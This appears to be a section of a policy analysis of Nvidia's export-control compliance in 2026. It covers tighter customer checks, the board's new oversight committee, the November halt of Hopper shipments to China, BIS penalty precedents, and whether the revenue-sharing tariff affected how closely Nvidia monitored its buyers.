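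Nvidia also became more selective about its customers in 2026. After the Super Micro indictment, it withdrew approval from half of the Asian companies it had cleared in advance to buy chips. It asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing power to Chinese companies, the same proportion BIS uses when interpreting a 2023 rule. In November it began asking cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies would not use the chips remotely. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

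Nvidia's directors took longer to act, at least in public. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company's audit committee, asking whether it had reviewed customer checks after the Super Micro indictment and what evidence it had seen for the claim of "no diversion". She also noted in the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner. On 17 November the board set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia says the committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Two weeks later the company created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board.

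It is hard to tell how thorough the earlier checks were. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Teter's closed-door testimony that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Mast is a critic of the company, but the board's decision to create a committee and a senior compliance post suggests it also saw a gap in the controls.

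### The halt in shipments to China

Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason on 17 November for stopping licensed shipments of Hopper chips to China and did not say whether the halt would be permanent. At least four events had happened around the same time.

- **Leadership:** Huang, the company's main advocate of sales to China, had resigned on 12 November. Reports had revealed his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities are investigating over possible chip smuggling. He returned as chief executive later that month.
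- **Regulation:** BIS had issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, the day before the announcement.
- **Congress:** Members of both parties were demanding answers from Nvidia about its sales and its customers.
- **Chinese import limits:** Beijing was still letting H200s into the mainland only in small batches.

The import limits could explain the halt on their own, since there is little point in sending chips that buyers cannot bring in, but they do not explain its timing well. They had already been in place for months, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products in that time. CBS News quoted Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, who thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Harvey Jones, the new chairman, said the next chief executive would have to navigate national security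 "very carefully". That remark fits Wu's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

The 25% tariff had not changed since January, so it cannot explain why Nvidia stopped in November, though it did reduce the profit Nvidia gave up by stopping. At Nvidia's usual margin, $2.4 billion of sales would leave about $1.8 billion after production costs, or $1.2 billion if the tariff applied to the full price. Both amounts are small compared with the company's quarterly profit of $65.3 billion. Nvidia does not appear to have said whether shipments resumed after Huang's return.

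### What recent penalties cost

Two recent BIS settlements show what a large supplier might pay for export violations. Cadence, the chip-design company, settled in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. The BIS penalty was $95 million, about twice the roughly $45 million in sales, and criminal penalties brought the total to more than $140 million. The sales had ended by 2021, so punishment took at least four years. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, which was probably also twice the value of the sales in question.

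Cadence's total penalty was about three times the value of the sales involved. Counting only a fine of that proportion, a seller with Nvidia's 75% margin would still profit on average if the chance of having to pay it were below about 24%. Epoch AI's 25% figure for detection can't be compared with this threshold, because it includes cases that journalists uncovered and that led to no penalty for any supplier.

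CNAS calculated that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. No BIS penalty against Nvidia or Super Micro over smuggled AI chips appears to be public. If BIS held Super Micro responsible for the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China, a fine of twice their value would be about $1 billion.

### Whether the charge changed anything

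In the model, a revenue share usually weakens a supplier's reason to check, unless the supplier is very unlikely to be caught. Nvidia's known checks mostly became stricter after the revenue-sharing charge began. The table lists Nvidia's main steps alongside other events at the time.

| Date | Outside event | Nvidia's known response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed | Stops selling to Megaspeed |
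| August 2025 | 15% charge agreed for the H20 | No change in checks reported |
| December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales with a 25% charge; prosecutors announce a $160 million smuggling case | Announces optional location software |
| January 2026 | 25% tariff and H200 licence terms take effect | No change in checks reported, beyond the new terms |
| March 2026 | Super Micro indictment | Later removes half of its pre-approved Asian buyers |
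| Early November 2026 | House Republicans ask Huang for a briefing | Requires South-East Asian partners to use the software |
| Mid-November 2026 | Huang resigns; remote-access rule | Halts Hopper shipments to China; creates board committee |
| 30 November 2026 | Huang due to testify the next day | Extends the software requirement; creates compliance post |

This does not show whether the charge affected how careful Nvidia was. The December 2025 software is the only step that closely followed news of a charge, and Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for months. Nvidia might also have tightened its checks further without the charge.

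The charge has also had little chance to affect monitoring. H20 sales were tiny, and the first sizeable H200 deliveries to the mainland came about three months before the halt. Most of Nvidia's new checks concern chips in South-East Asia, which do not usually incur the tariff. Any direct effect would be on how closely Nvidia monitors its licensed buyers in China, and almost nothing about that is public.

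The licence terms are secret too, so outsiders cannot tell which checks Nvidia chose to make and which BIS required. Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed H200 licence requirements, according to *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), a Seattle Chinese Times summary of Reuters reporting. It is unclear whether their suggestions changed the final terms.

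The timing fits better with the view that suppliers respond to investigations, penalties and the threat of losing business. Nvidia dropped Megaspeed after inspectors met obstacles, cut its list of buyers after an indictment, and announced its broadest measures the day before its chief executive appeared before Congress. It also tightened checks after it had stopped selling to China, when it no longer had profits from those licences to protect. It still had a much larger business elsewhere, which the remote-access rule and the bills in Congress could restrict.

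Other facts fit that view less well. Huang was still defending Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed in October 2026, seven months after the Super Micro indictment. Nvidia also kept Super Micro as a partner, although a company afraid of penalties might have dropped it. Dropping a partner that brings in 9% of revenue would have been expensive, however, and prosecutors had not charged Super Micro itself. The alleged dummy servers also suggest that the threat of punishment can lead people to hide violations instead of avoiding them.

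Testing whether the tariff changed how often suppliers inspect buyers would require records that Nvidia and AMD do not publish. Researchers could compare each company's inspection rates for buyers whose chips incurred the tariff and similar buyers whose chips did not, before and after January 2026. They would also need the licence terms, since BIS may have required more checks on the Chinese buyers.
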